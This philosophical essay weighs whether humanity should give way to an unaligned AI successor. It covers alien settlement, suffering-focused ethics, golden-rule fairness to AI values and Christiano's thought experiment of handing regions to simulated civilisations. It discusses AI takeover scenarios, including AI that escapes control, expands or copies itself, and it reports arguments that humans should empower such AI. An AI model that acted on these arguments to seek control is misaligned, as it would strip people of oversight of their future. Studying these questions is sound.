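Soares thinks the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light years away. He also expects any aliens that evolved before humans to be too far away to have reached Earth yet, so those with a billion-year head start are probably more than a billion light years away. On this view, humanity's choices determine what happens within about 250 million light years of Earth. That region is less than a hundred-thousandth of the volume humanity could reach if nobody else were there.

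The small size of the sphere doesn't affect the break-even risk, which depends only on the ratio of the losses. It matters more whether anyone else would use those stars. If expanding civilisations are only a few hundred million light years away, they would settle those stars quickly by cosmic standards. Soares thinks extinction would be a huge loss mainly because he expects aliens to use the stars much less well.

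### How well aliens would use it

Proponents of civ-saturation also assume that other civilisations would create about as much value from the same resources as humanity would. Their speculative guess is 95–99% as much, but they use 90% to be cautious. Multiplying this by 84% gives about 75%, so only about a quarter of the value of humanity's future would be lost if it died out.

Some people argue that nobody knows what either humans or aliens would do with galaxies, and that there is no obvious reason to think humanity is unusual. This is convincing if one gives equal weight to what humans and aliens care about, but less so if one judges by one's own values. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that what people would want after reflection depends partly on human culture and the structure of human brains. If so, a human civilisation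 is more likely than an alien one to share those values, even if nobody knows anything about the aliens.

The 75% also can't be used directly in the break-even formula, because it compares aliens with humanity's average prospects. Those include the chance that humans build an unaligned AI, whereas *a* is the value of succeeding with aligned AI. If half of the human futures that spread into space had aligned AI and the rest were worthless, the average would be 0.5 and *e* would be 75% of that, or 0.375.

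One objection is that even if aliens would do as well on average, people can work to improve humanity's future but can't influence aliens billions of light years away. However, aliens may be trying to improve their futures too, and a fair comparison of averages already includes those efforts. The objection is stronger if people today have an unusually good opportunity. If humanity has a 90% chance of aligned AI, as in Christiano's gamble, its prospects may be much better than those of a typical civilisation.

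Disagreement about alien values affects *e* more than the astronomy does. Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with unaligned AI. If humans never built superintelligence, he would put the chance of evolved aliens overpowering them at 50% and the chance of alien-built AI doing so at 30%. Suppose the same five-to-three ratio applied to whoever replaced humanity, and the alien-built AIs were worthless. Greenblatt's value of 0.5–0.9 for aliens and the 84% recovery would then put *e* between 0.26 and 0.47. Using Soares's low opinion of aliens instead would put *e* below 0.01.

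### AIs that keep others out

A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that a takeover by an expanding AI with worthless aims could be worse than a catastrophe that leaves space open to others. If aliens would use resources as well as humans, such an AI would waste all of humanity's share, whereas extinction would waste 36% of it on Finnveden's figures and 16% on Cook's. Preventing the takeover would then be worth about three times as much as preventing extinction on Finnveden's figures, and about six times as much on Cook's.

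Suppose *e* is 0.4 and aligned AI is worth 1. A 10% chance of extinction lowers expected value by 0.06, because extinction loses only 0.6, while a 10% chance of a worthless, expanding AI lowers it by 0.1. Humanity should prefer even a 15% risk of extinction, which lowers expected value by 0.09, to that 10% chance of a worthless AI. Christiano's gamble is now worth 0.94 instead of 0.9, so fewer AIs count as good successors. The extinction risk at which gambling on aligned AI is only as good as accepting a successor worth 0.7 rises from 30% to 50%. A successor worth 0.3 would be worse than certain extinction.

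An AI that destroyed humanity would not necessarily expand into space. It might kill everyone before it was able to survive afterwards, since doing both takes more ability. Developers may also train AIs not to care about their own survival or long-term influence. An AI that did expand might meet aliens who were stronger or who could trade with it.

People who take the asymmetry seriously could try to make unaligned AIs less likely to spread. If extinction preserves 75% of the value of humanity's average future, a one-percentage-point cut in the chance that a worthless AI expands does three times as much good as an equal cut in the risk of extinction. Developers could, for example, first train an AI to have the values they would prefer it to have if alignment failed, and change those values only once they knew they could correct the AI. This might not work, because an AI that has escaped its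 developers' control may not have learned the fallback values either.

### When an empty universe is better

On suffering-focused views, preventing suffering is much more important than creating happiness. People with these views may prefer an empty universe to many futures with nonhuman successors, and even to some human futures. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* argues that people with these views should pay particular attention to AI, because nobody can confidently rule out that it will cause large-scale suffering.

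On views that give suffering more weight than happiness, a future can contain far more happiness than suffering and still be worse than nothing. Suppose a human future contains 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. It is worth 95 if the two count equally, but −50 if suffering counts thirty times as much.

An expanding civilisation could do more harm than good even if suffering gets no extra weight. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled what would happen if something like today's world, including its farmed and wild animals, spread through space. The result was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight. They stress that changing other uncertain assumptions could also reverse the result.

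However, extinction may not leave the universe empty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that people who expect human expansion to be bad should expect expansion by others to be even worse, because others are less likely to share their concerns. Suppose an alien future would contain the same 100 units of happiness but 10 of suffering. With suffering counting thirty times as much as happiness, that future is worth −200. If there is a 30% chance that aliens replace humanity, extinction is worth −60, slightly worse than the human future's −50. If the chance is 20%, extinction is worth −40, slightly better than the human future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that future humans might be able to relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere.

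From this perspective, an AI that kept others out and filled the galaxies with lifeless paperclips would produce a future worth zero, which is better than either the human or the alien future in this example. But an AI with that goal might also create vast numbers of digital workers and not care whether they suffered. Someone focused on suffering would care much more about whether a successor would use suffering minds as tools than about whether it would create anything good.

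### Whether humanity's survival is good

Less extreme views also give some reason to doubt that humanity's survival would be good. Mogensen examines several theories of value and finds that some arguments for extinction fail, but some arguments for survival are weaker than they seem.

Negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible and give no weight to happiness. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that they would have to approve of a weapon that killed everyone painlessly. Mogensen points out that Smart's objection leaves out animals. Suffering would end only if every creature that can suffer died out, and the extinction of humans alone might not even reduce it.

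A more common view is that creating miserable people makes the world worse, but creating happy people doesn't make it better. Any future with people in it will contain some miserable ones, so this view seems to imply that extinction is better. Mogensen replies that this follows only if something bad plus something neutral is always bad overall, which people who hold the view have reason to deny.

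In his example, Afryea lives alone with a welfare of 5. Adding Beom-seok, with a welfare of 1, is neutral and so doesn't make the world worse. Giving each of them 4 instead is an improvement, because they are now equal and have more in total. The final world is therefore no worse than the original, even though Afryea is worse off and the only other change, adding Beom-seok, is neutral. Adding happy lives can cancel out bad things in this way, but it can also cancel out good things, so the view doesn't imply that survival is better than extinction either.

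Total utilitarianism supports survival more directly, if the happiness humans add outweighs the suffering they cause and the happiness of any animals they displace. But some utilitarians think that adding a life improves the world only if its welfare is above a positive critical level, *c*. A life with welfare *w* then contributes *w* − *c*. If *c* is 10, a billion people with mildly pleasant lives with welfare 5 make the world worse by 5 billion units.

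Most wild animals probably have welfare below any critical level high enough to satisfy the intuitions behind the theory. The same could be true of some digital minds, such as the copies of uploaded people that Hanson imagines existing for only minutes or hours to complete a single task. On this view, a successor that filled the galaxies with beings who enjoy their short lives could produce a worse outcome than if it had left the galaxies empty.

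People who are unsure about the critical level should also be somewhat pessimistic. Someone with confidence *p* in total utilitarianism and 1 − *p* in a critical level of *c* should act roughly as if the level were (1 − *p*)*c*. For example, with 80% confidence in total utilitarianism and 20% in a critical level of 10, the effective level is 2. Mogensen knows of no plausible theory of this type with a negative critical level, which would be needed to bring the average back to zero. Average utilitarianism might offset this, but it is hard to compare the stakes under the two theories.

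Other philosophers would preserve humanity because it is valuable in itself, even if something better could replace it. Mogensen thinks this argument supports survival less than its defenders claim. In his view, preserving something for its own sake is appropriate only if it is good on the whole, and a species that causes enough suffering may not be. The same reasoning would also support protecting the species and ecosystems that humans are destroying.

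Mogensen also observes that there is a limit to how badly things can go on Earth without humanity. In one to two billion years the brightening sun will boil away the seas, and animal suffering will end. Humans or their successors could spread suffering much further and make it last much longer. But another species that left Earth before then could do the same, and so could aliens who arrived here, so a cautious person can't count on extinction to prevent the worst outcomes.

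## Whether fairness to other value systems requires giving way

A person could accept every estimate of what a successor would do with the universe and still think humanity has no right to insist on its own way. If the successor wants the galaxies as much as humans do, keeping them for human purposes may be unfair, even if humans would prefer the result.

Fairness to other value systems can mean tolerance, sharing or empowerment, in order from least to most demanding. Tolerance means not killing, robbing or enslaving existing agents just because they want different things. Sharing means also giving them some of the resources and a say in what happens. Empowerment means creating new agents with different values and handing the future to them. Only empowerment would require humanity to give way to an AI that nobody has built yet, and a good argument for tolerance or sharing may give no support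 to empowerment.

### The golden rule

Under the golden rule, people should treat others as they would want to be treated. Confucius, Hillel and the Gospels all have versions of it. Christiano finds it very compelling, and not only because people who expect to meet again benefit from being kind to each other. He wants to relieve the suffering of very poor people and animals in factory farms even though they can offer him little in return, largely because he would have wanted them to help him if their positions were reversed.

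He has similar intuitions about aliens. He would hesitate to let the people of Earth take advantage of the people of Alpha Centauri, for many of the same reasons he would object to one country doing it to another.

Christiano continues that if alignment is difficult, humanity's relationship with an unaligned AI may resemble its relationship with aliens. In a sense humans have all the power, because they got here first. They could refuse to build any unaligned AI, but they might then run a significant risk of extinction, or of building an AI that nobody would be happy with. He suggests that a "good cosmic citizen" might prefer to hand control to an utterly alien AI.

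The break-even formula can include this kind of fairness. Suppose humans and the successor each value their own control of the universe at 1, the other's control at *v*, and extinction at 0. Let *w* be the weight that humanity gives to the successor's preferences compared with its own. Holding out is then worth (1 − *p*)(1 + *wv*) and handing over is worth *v* + *w*, so the break-even risk is

(1 − *v*)(1 − *w*) / (1 + *wv*).

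For a successor worth 0.25 to humans, the break-even risk is 75% if its preferences count for nothing, 66% if they count a tenth as much as human ones and 33% if they count half as much. If they count equally, it is zero, so someone completely impartial between the two sides would not accept any risk of extinction to keep humans in charge.

But the argument for giving way depends on the risk of extinction. If humanity could keep control safely, giving both value systems equal weight would make the two options equally good, and the successor would have no better claim than humans. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* points out that the rule advises only equal treatment, which is far less demanding than loving one's neighbour as oneself. Equal treatment might entitle a successor to half the galaxies, but it could justify giving up all of them only if sharing were impossible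 and refusing to give way might leave them to nobody.

### Where the symmetry fails

Christiano would find his argument extremely compelling if humanity and the AI were totally symmetrical, both coming from exactly the same distribution of possible civilisations. If two civilisations were picked at random from all those that evolution might produce, and one were put in charge of the other's fate, the one in charge would be there by luck and could easily have been in the other's place.

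Small differences between the two would hardly matter. Christiano doubts that life in a civilisation would be worth less because its planets were 10% smaller, or because somebody had chosen a few chance events to make intelligent life more likely. His intuitions about such cases are weak but seem reasonable.

Real AIs differ from humans much more than that. Companies typically build AIs to do useful work and select them for doing it well. An AI may never have had parents, or neighbours whose help it needed. Someone who imagines being born into an alien civilisation can suppose that it faced many of the same problems as their own, but they have much less reason to suppose this of an AI. Christiano accepts that there are almost certainly differences, and says they make the situation very confusing.

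An unbuilt AI also has nothing to lose, whereas any people on Alpha Centauri would have lives and plans that Earth could ruin. The formula above gives weight *w* to the successor's preferences even when humanity holds out and the successor never exists. People who think that only actual beings have claims would object to this.

It is also unclear which AI would have the claim. Developers could build countless different AIs, most with incompatible aims, and giving the universe to one would frustrate the aims of the others as surely as keeping it would. A neighbouring alien civilisation would be a specific claimant, whereas "unaligned AI" is a category containing many possible claimants. Fairness can't require humanity to give way to all of them at once, so people would still have to choose, presumably by asking which AI had the best aims.

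Finally, many possible successors would never have given way to humans. The golden rule doesn't require others to return the favour, which is why it can cover animals in factory farms. But rescuing a pig does not give the pig lasting power over everyone else. A policy of giving way to any agent that wants the universe would transfer it from generous agents to ruthless ones. (Christiano tries to avoid this with a scheme in which civilisations test one another's generosity through simulations, though that argument relies more on decision theory than on sympathy.)

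Even putting oneself in another's place is hard when the other is an AI. *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) contrasts this approach with that of the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, who urged people to extend the concern they already feel for those nearby to people further away. Someone who tries to imagine being an AI with no feelings may end up imagining a human in a metal body. Mengzi's method avoids this because people start with what they care about in their friends and family and check whether the AI has it too. The method would also support concern for an AI only to the extent that the AI resembled their friends and family in ways that matter.

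### Whether satisfying a preference is good in itself

The golden rule argument assumes that what the successor wants matters, whatever that is. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* says this is basically what the golden rule implies. Its author would want others to satisfy his preferences rather than always make him happier, so he thinks the nicest way to treat others is to satisfy theirs.

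In 2021 Carlsmith tested this idea on Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. He began with cases that make the idea attractive. In one, someone who wants to do Carlsmith a favour can either buy him a luxury cruise or raise the chance of a future utopia by 5%. Carlsmith asks for the utopia, though he will never see it, and would be very annoyed to be sent on the cruise for his own good. In another, an altruist can give Sally and Bob five units of pleasure each, or give Sally nine and Bob none. Bob cares mostly about Sally, and both want her to have the nine. An altruist who insists on the even split because it adds up to ten is imposing a plan that neither wants.

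Carlsmith extends this sympathy surprisingly far. If a man desperately wanted the number of tennis balls in a distant box to be even, Carlsmith would happily add one, though the man would never find out. Carlsmith would also make a few paperclips for a Clippy that lay awake at night picturing them shining in the sun.

He has less sympathy for Clippy if it has no consciousness or emotion and is just a mobile factory that turns raw materials into paperclips. But if satisfying preferences is what matters, it is not obvious why a being must be able to feel for its preferences to count. On the other hand, if any system that reliably pushes the world in some direction counts as having preferences, viruses, thermostats and forest fires might have them too.

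Larger conflicts are a more serious problem. If distant star systems held enough paperclip maximisers, building paperclip factories on Earth would satisfy more preferences than saving lives or creating a flourishing civilisation, even though the distant AIs would never know. Carlsmith would not build the factories. He imagines a machine that keeps producing AIs with randomly chosen goals, while a conscientious altruist elsewhere in the universe rushes to satisfy each new one, and so devotes their life to making the world random.

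Sadists make the problem worse. If enough of them want suffering in a patch of desert that they will never see, their preferences could outweigh those of whoever has to suffer there. Refusing to count sadistic preferences would mean judging preferences by their content, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

Carlsmith concludes that altruists have to accept some responsibility for choosing what they promote. He compares them to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees wherever he went, perhaps even on farms whose owners would have preferred cherries. Altruists can still do a lot to help others on their own terms, especially those who already share the world with them.

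This seems right, and it means that *w* can't be the same for every successor. It might be fairly high for a civilisation of strange but happy artists, close to zero for an unconscious factory and negative for a sadist. Being fair to a successor therefore still requires judging whether its aims are good. A commenter on one of Carlsmith's later essays complained that paperclips bias the discussion because they are exceptionally dull, while most alien aims might be more like unfamiliar music, which people can admire without enjoying. This is a reason for optimism about some successors, but only if there is something to admire in their aims.

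### Tolerance and the use of the galaxies

Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), argues that discussions of AI risk often make humans sound like paperclip maximisers with better goals. Clippy, the paperclip maximiser of the title, would kill everyone to get atoms for paperclips. A total utilitarian with enough power would, in theory, do the same to make room for whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. A nice agent, in Carlsmith's sense, gives some weight to what others want, which is different from preferring pleasure to paperclips. For such an agent, the fact that others don't want to die is itself a reason not to kill them.

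He thinks people should try to be agents whom aliens would not need to fear if the aliens discovered they were about to create humans. That means not killing or oppressing the aliens, and helping them on their own terms when doing so requires little sacrifice, but it doesn't mean adopting their goals.

Much of this niceness consists of respecting boundaries. Carlsmith imagines a human sect that arose in the 1960s, whose kind and law-abiding members spend their spare money on paperclips. They keep boxes of them in their gardens and living rooms, and the richer ones own warehouses. A utilitarian might regret the waste, but a liberal society tolerates hobbies even when they use resources badly, so the paperclips are no more anyone else's business than collecting stamps or listening to noise music.

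Suppose the sect becomes more powerful than all other groups combined, entirely through hard work and fair dealing. Everyone else keeps a secure and very generous territory, nobody suffers, and the sect turns nearly all the galaxies into paperclips. Carlsmith still thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it differs in kind from an AI killing people and taking their property. Distant galaxies don't meaningfully belong to humanity, so the dispute is more like two countries racing to settle uninhabited land than a country defending itself against an invader.

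This distinction limits what humanity may do to keep control. People can use force against an AI that is attacking them, but it is much harder to justify destroying a peaceful society of AIs just because it would use the stars badly. Carlsmith thinks he should probably leave harmless aliens mostly alone, even if they spent all their resources on paperclips and he were strong enough to take over. Tolerance would not extend to aliens who tortured their children, or to an AI that filled its own territory with suffering digital minds.

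However, tolerance doesn't require people to give the galaxies away. If nobody owns them, humans may compete for them peacefully, just as the sect did. Tolerance also doesn't require anyone to found the sect. Refusing to build an AI doesn't invade its home or break an agreement with it, so people can respect every existing agent's boundaries and still refuse to create a rival.

Carlsmith is unusually open to extending tolerance to AIs that aren't conscious. He imagines aliens who examine humans and conclude that they have no rights because they lack the mental machinery the aliens think matters. People would hope for more caution from such aliens, and perhaps owe AIs the same. This is a good argument against torturing or destroying AIs whose nature is unclear, but a much weaker one for letting them decide what happens to everything else, since a universe run by unconscious agents might contain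 no joy at all.

Boundaries are also hard to draw. Another commenter gave the example of parents, who may vaccinate their children and send them to school against the children's will but may not abuse them. Society distinguishes these cases mostly by how much harm they do, so the idea of a boundary explains little of the difference. Carlsmith admits that his ethic is unsettled and that it draws on particular human values rather than being neutral between all possible agents.

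### Sharing with AIs that already exist

Carlsmith's case for sharing begins with a proposal by Yudkowsky, who imagines a team of programmers able to use a superintelligence to determine the future. Yudkowsky thinks they should have it do what all living humans would want if they were wiser and better informed, to the extent that those humans would agree. The programmers could get more of what they want by leaving everyone else out. Yudkowsky would include everyone partly to be fair, to avoid being a jerk, and to act as you would want others to act in your place.

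Carlsmith argues that these reasons extend beyond humanity. If intelligent AIs that are moral patients already live alongside people when the programmers make their decision, excluding them just for not being human would be speciesist. The programmers could instead exclude AIs on the grounds that their different values would make the future worse, but the same reasoning would apply to the many humans whose values also differ and, taken far enough, to everyone except the programmers themselves.

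The argument is strong, but it is about which beings get a say once they exist. Yudkowsky himself advises against creating AIs with moral status and different values until people are much better prepared. Carlsmith agrees, though he fears that people will create them anyway and need another plan.

Any agreement to share also has to account for copying. Suppose ten billion humans agree to divide the universe equally, person by person, with a million AIs, and the number of AIs then doubles every month. The AIs outnumber the humans within 14 months, and after two years the human share is about 0.06%, so the humans have handed over nearly everything. Fixing each group's share in advance would prevent this, but people would then have to decide how much each group deserved, and a group could still try to gain by splitting into several.

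How a party gains power also matters. One commenter suggested giving each moral patient the influence it would have had if nobody had seized power unfairly. An AI that wanted paperclips and took over by force would still get some, and a dictator would still get some of what he wanted, but neither would gain by seizing power. This proposal would be hard to calculate and harder to enforce, but it shows why sharing influence with an AI is different from surrendering to it.

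Sharing also has practical benefits. Tolerant societies attract talent and waste less on conflict, and Carlsmith mentions the German scientists who worked on the Manhattan Project rather than for the Nazis. AIs that expected a fair share of the future would have more reason to help humans build it. These benefits depend on the two sides having comparable power, at least for a while. Yudkowsky expects one side to have nearly all the power, which would leave it little practical reason to compromise.

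A fair procedure would not guarantee a good result either. Carlsmith describes a future in which every transaction is legal, but conscious beings gradually lose their property to more efficient competitors until no love, beauty or experience remains. Unless these things happen to survive on their own, some of those who care about them must keep enough power to protect them. People who believe in sharing power therefore have a reason to keep a substantial share themselves.

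### The charge of partiality

Hanson suspects that much of the fear of AI is favouritism towards one's own kind. After a series of conversations about AI risk, he wrote in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that how far people treated AIs as "other" best explained their disagreements. He thinks people are more inclined to take sides between humans and AIs than between almost any other "us" and "them".

In his Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson compares this to forbidding anyone to leave Earth. Space is much bigger than Earth, so people living there would eventually dominate and might kill everyone who had stayed behind. Hanson thinks it would be a mistake to keep everyone at home for this reason. Supporting one's own side might make sense once both groups exist, but there is no rivalry before anyone lives in space. He likewise sees AIs as descendants who would spread into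 the space of possible minds, of which humans occupy a tiny corner. In *To Imagine AI Imagine No AI*, he adds that partiality towards people on Earth would be "infertile", because evolution does not generally select for it, and that it would sacrifice every other group that could have benefited from a larger economy.

The comparison is useful against people who object to any descendants unlike themselves. But settlers in space would start out as humans, with human bodies and upbringings, and their values would probably change slowly. An AI is much less certain to begin with anything similar. Whether evolution favours an attitude also has little to do with whether the attitude is right. Evolution often favours cruelty, and it might well favour an AI that harmed everyone else by copying itself.

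Hanson's point about timing is also an argument against empowerment. If nobody can be the rival of a being that doesn't exist yet, it is hard to see how anyone could already owe it a planet, let alone the universe.

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith responds to Hanson's charge that it is prejudiced to fear future AIs more than future humans. As Carlsmith lays out the argument, people have this extra fear because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks neither belief is true, so the extra fear must be arbitrary. Carlsmith thinks the dispute is about whether the beliefs are true. If they are, fearing AIs more is no more prejudiced than fearing an invading army more than one's neighbours.

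To test whether someone fears an AI takeover only because the AIs are machines, Carlsmith suggests retelling the story with conscious people who have the same goals and power. Anyone who finds these people much less frightening may have been reacting to the word "machine", while a reader whose fear is unchanged is worried about what they would do.

Carlsmith doesn't entirely dismiss Hanson. The *1-page outline of Carlsmith's otherness and control series* quotes him as saying that he still feels some discomfort about trying to control future humans' values, and that Hanson is right to connect this to controlling AIs' values. Some philosophers, including Bernard Williams, would instead defend loyalty to humans for its own sake, but someone who rejects this loyalty can still have good reasons to fear particular AIs.

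Soares argues that cosmopolitans, who care about all kinds of minds, should still care which AI takes over. He warns that AIs, like aliens, may not share human tolerance. People who want a universe with room for many ways of life therefore have to make sure that their successor wants this too. An AI without such values could erase every culture but its own, so giving way to it out of respect for diversity could help end diversity.

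Comparing AIs to children makes the charge of partiality more persuasive than it should be, because it sounds mean to refuse to make room for one's children, but not for an automated PepsiCo, which is Christiano's example. Many people who hope for the best from AI descendants accept that handing the universe to a paperclip maximiser would be a problem, but don't believe a real AI would have such uninteresting goals. Christiano thinks their confidence is unjustified.

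Christiano points out that both sides of the debate can want morally valuable AIs to fill the universe eventually. They disagree about whether to hand the universe to whatever AI people can build today. Indiscriminate sympathy could also be bad for AIs, because people who side with any system that developers have optimised to seem sympathetic lose the ability to favour the ones that deserve it. He would instead have people study what each AI is actually like, and treat it compassionately while they are unsure whether it can suffer.

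### Creating someone for their own sake

Some versions of the golden rule apply to beings that don't exist yet. Christiano (2014), in *The golden rule*, treats other people's preferences about coming into existence as he would treat his own, though he acknowledges problems with counting the preferences of merely possible people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, argues that creating someone who will have a wonderful life does something very significant for them. He would hope that anyone deciding whether to create him would not be indifferent. He disagrees with philosophers such as Jan Narveson, who hold that a person's future happiness is not in itself a reason to create them.

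If Carlsmith is right, never building a happy AI civilisation could be a loss for its members, even though they would never exist. This makes the golden rule argument stronger than it seemed when we counted only existing agents. But the argument supports creating happy beings in general, and humans with aligned AI could also create enormous numbers of them. It favours the successor only if the successor would create more happiness, or if refusing to give way would probably leave nobody able to create happy beings.

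Giving someone a good life also doesn't require giving them control of everyone else's. Parents can have a child for the child's sake without giving the child power over everyone else, and people could likewise create AIs, treat them well and give them a share of the galaxies.

Some possible agents would not want people to create them. Carlsmith noted in his essay on altruism towards Clippy that Clippy, a hypothetical paperclip-maximising AI, wants paperclips and has no particular wish to exist. If people could use the same metal and energy to make more paperclips than Clippy would make in its lifetime, Clippy would prefer them to do that. The most considerate thing to do for Clippy may therefore be to build a paperclip factory instead of the AI.

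Trying to satisfy the preferences of all possible agents would be hopeless anyway. For every agent that ranks the possible futures in one order, another ranks them in the reverse order, so their preferences might all cancel out and leave no reason to do anything. Avoiding this requires caring more about some possible beings than others, such as those whose lives would be happy. The support for empowerment then comes mostly from the value of those lives, and very little from fairness to the value systems of the beings who would live them.

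### Whether shaping an AI's values wrongs it

Aligning an AI at all might still be unfair. If it is wrong to force one's values on another mind, perhaps developers should let an AI's values develop freely, even if they end up very different from human ones.

Bradley and Saad explore this through the story of Emma, a computer emulation that a fictional company builds from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company repeatedly makes her believe she has escaped, and watches whether she tries to copy herself or attack her enemies. When she makes a bad choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It uses fear and stress to get rid of unwanted thoughts, until she sincerely holds the values it has chosen. One stage takes less than two years in the outside world but about ten million years for her. The company then sells copies of her as cheap labour.

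They list ten ways in which the company probably wrongs her. These include brainwashing her, deceiving her, stunting her abilities, and making her work without fair pay or any political rights. Creating her for this purpose may itself be wrong, and so may deleting the many versions that fail.

One reply is that developers could make an AI that is happy to serve. Bradley and Saad discuss other philosophers' example of a conscious space probe that deeply wants to dive into the sun and send back data. They argue that even if creating the probe were acceptable, Emma's case is different because nobody knows how to give her the right values from the beginning. The company has to instil them through long training, and any consent she gives afterwards comes from a mind that the training has altered. She also can't give informed consent while the company is deceiving her about where she is and what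 is happening to her.

Giving Emma enough pleasure to make up for the harm wouldn't solve the problem either. Someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague wrongs her even if they previously helped her get a large pay rise. And later versions of Emma can't receive compensation on behalf of earlier ones that no longer exist.

These wrongs don't depend on being sure that Emma has feelings. Bradley and Saad think it is reasonable to give an emulation at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests, but argue that even a 1% chance would make Emma's treatment hard to justify. They apply the same reasoning to advanced successors of today's language models, though it is less clear that those systems would be moral patients.

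Their story is deliberately extreme, and not all shaping of values is brainwashing. Every process that produces a mind, including human upbringing, gives it some values. An AI that nobody tried to align would get its values from whatever its training happened to reward, and those values would be no more its own than values chosen deliberately. The more serious complaint is about the methods and about shaping a mind mainly for the benefit of its makers.

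Bradley and Saad accordingly conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning AIs that merit moral consideration until people know how to treat them ethically. Rather than recommend building unaligned AIs, they suggest a global moratorium on more advanced systems, though they admit this may be unrealistic.

A handover would avoid only some of the wrongs on their list. The successor would not have to work for humans without pay, and it would have political power. But it would be reckless to give the universe to an AI without testing it thoroughly, and the tests would probably involve watching it constantly, deceiving it about whether its choices were real and discarding candidates that failed. Anyone who objects to alignment because of how it treats AIs should object to the search for a good successor for similar reasons. Waiting would avoid mistreating either kind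 of AI, but it would leave humanity exposed for longer to the risk of extinction that made Christiano's cosmic citizen consider giving way.

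## The argument from exchange between civilisations

A civilisation that gives way to a successor might get something in return, even from beings it will never meet. Christiano's 2018 post describes a plan for achieving this, and uses it to argue that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors and that even a civilisation pursuing its own values could have reason to hand over to them. He doesn't propose that anyone carry out the plan, which he calls completely insane and a hideously intractable way to make an AI.

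### How the exchange would work

The successor in this thought experiment is a whole simulated civilisation. Its makers simulate a planet like Earth and let life evolve, restarting as often as they need to, until a species with human-level intelligence has built a civilisation slightly less advanced than the makers' own. Then they show its members the real world and put them in charge of it.

A commenter asked why a less advanced civilisation would do better than its makers. Christiano replied that it would run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than its makers, and would quickly overtake them. He added that an ecological disaster could not kill it, and that it would find alignment easier because it would not think much more slowly than any AI it built. He compared its position to that of humans who had learned to upload their minds efficiently.

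Another commenter used a similar comparison to object to the plan. If the simulation worked, they argued, it would produce beings who were basically human, and people could get much the same result by uploading themselves. Neither method would stop somebody else from building an unaligned AI. That is a good reason not to attempt the plan, but Christiano only needs the plan to test whether a civilisation could have reason to give its world to aliens.

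If every civilisation follows the plan, each gives its home to aliens that evolved in its computer simulations, while aliens elsewhere give theirs to simulated creatures like its own members. Christiano calls this an interstellar shuffle and thinks it would be much better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction.

A civilisation gets a new home only in the sense that a simulated civilisation of the same kind takes over somewhere else. It gains from this if it wants its values to succeed, no matter where. People who care only about their own descendants would gain nothing from a human-like civilisation running a distant galaxy. Christiano raises a related worry, though he is sceptical of it: people might hate to swap their own universe for an alien simulation, which would make the exchange a moral catastrophe.

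### A hundred civilisations

A simple example shows who gains and who loses. There are 100 civilisations, each of a different kind, and each controls one region of space. Each can gamble on aligned AI, with a 10% chance of extinction, or give its region to a simulated civilisation, which faces no further risk. Simulators can't choose what evolves, so all 100 kinds are equally likely to appear. For simplicity, each civilisation values a region at 1 if its own kind controls it and at 0 otherwise.

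If everyone gambles, an average of 90 regions stay in use and 10 end up empty. If everyone swaps, no region is empty, and each kind can expect to control one region instead of 0.9. Every kind is better off, although each thinks the others' regions are worthless.

Now suppose only 10 of the 100 kinds are willing to swap, and they hand their regions to whatever evolves first. On average, the willing kinds end up with one of their ten regions between them, when they could have kept nine by gambling. The unwilling kinds receive the other nine and keep 81 of their own. Christiano objects to this transfer from nice civilisations to mean ones, though he accepts that some moral views would allow it.

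His solution is for the simulators to test the simulated civilisation before letting it out. They can watch it closely to find out whether it would itself give control to simulated aliens rather than risk extinction, and release it only if it would. Civilisations willing to give up control then exchange it only with each other, and the rest face the risk of extinction.

| What the civilisations do | Regions held by the ten kinds | Regions held by the other ninety | Empty regions |
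|---|---|---|---|
| All gamble | 9 | 81 | 10 |
| All swap | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Only the ten swap, without a test | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| Only the ten swap, with a perfect test | 10 | 81 | 9 |

Without a test, a willing civilisation can expect a share of a region equal to the proportion of civilisations that are willing. Swapping therefore beats gambling only if more than 90% are willing, and even then unwilling civilisations do better than willing ones. With a perfect test, a willing civilisation can expect a full region, however few others are willing.

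The test would have to be very good, because unwilling kinds are much more common. If it passes every willing kind but also 2% of the unwilling ones, about 15% of the regions go to unwilling kinds. A willing kind can then expect only 0.85 of a region and would have done better to gamble. In this example, the test can pass at most about 1.2% of the unwilling kinds before gambling becomes the better choice.

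Rarity also increases the resources needed for the search. If one civilisation in ten is willing, simulators have to run ten simulations on average to find one, ten times as many as if every civilisation were willing. Christiano thinks the proportion makes little other difference. Since avoiding the gamble gains 0.1 of a region, each simulation has to use less than 0.01 of a region's resources to be worthwhile. That limit is generous when a region contains many galaxies, but the simulators would have only a single planet's resources to use, and they could die out while they searched.

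Christiano suggests ways to reduce the computation needed. Simulators could study individuals or small groups as they make especially relevant decisions, and he imagines that one could predict what modern humanity would do without ever simulating more than 100,000 people. Simulators could also evolve life under artificial conditions, then put it in a realistic world with a convincing fossil record and sky, since the creatures only need to believe that they evolved naturally. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* that such a world could leave out a great deal, including the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, as long as the inhabitants noticed nothing odd.

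The harm to the simulated creatures could be much greater. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Christiano's post, worried that an unaligned AI might create huge numbers of suffering minds because pain was an efficient way to control them. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* extends the worry to the simulated civilisations, which would probably feel something like pain and would not automatically have their makers' empathy. A search that ran ten complete histories would include the disease and war in all ten. The makers would then have to decide what to do with the nine populations that failed, and switching them off would look a lot like killing them.

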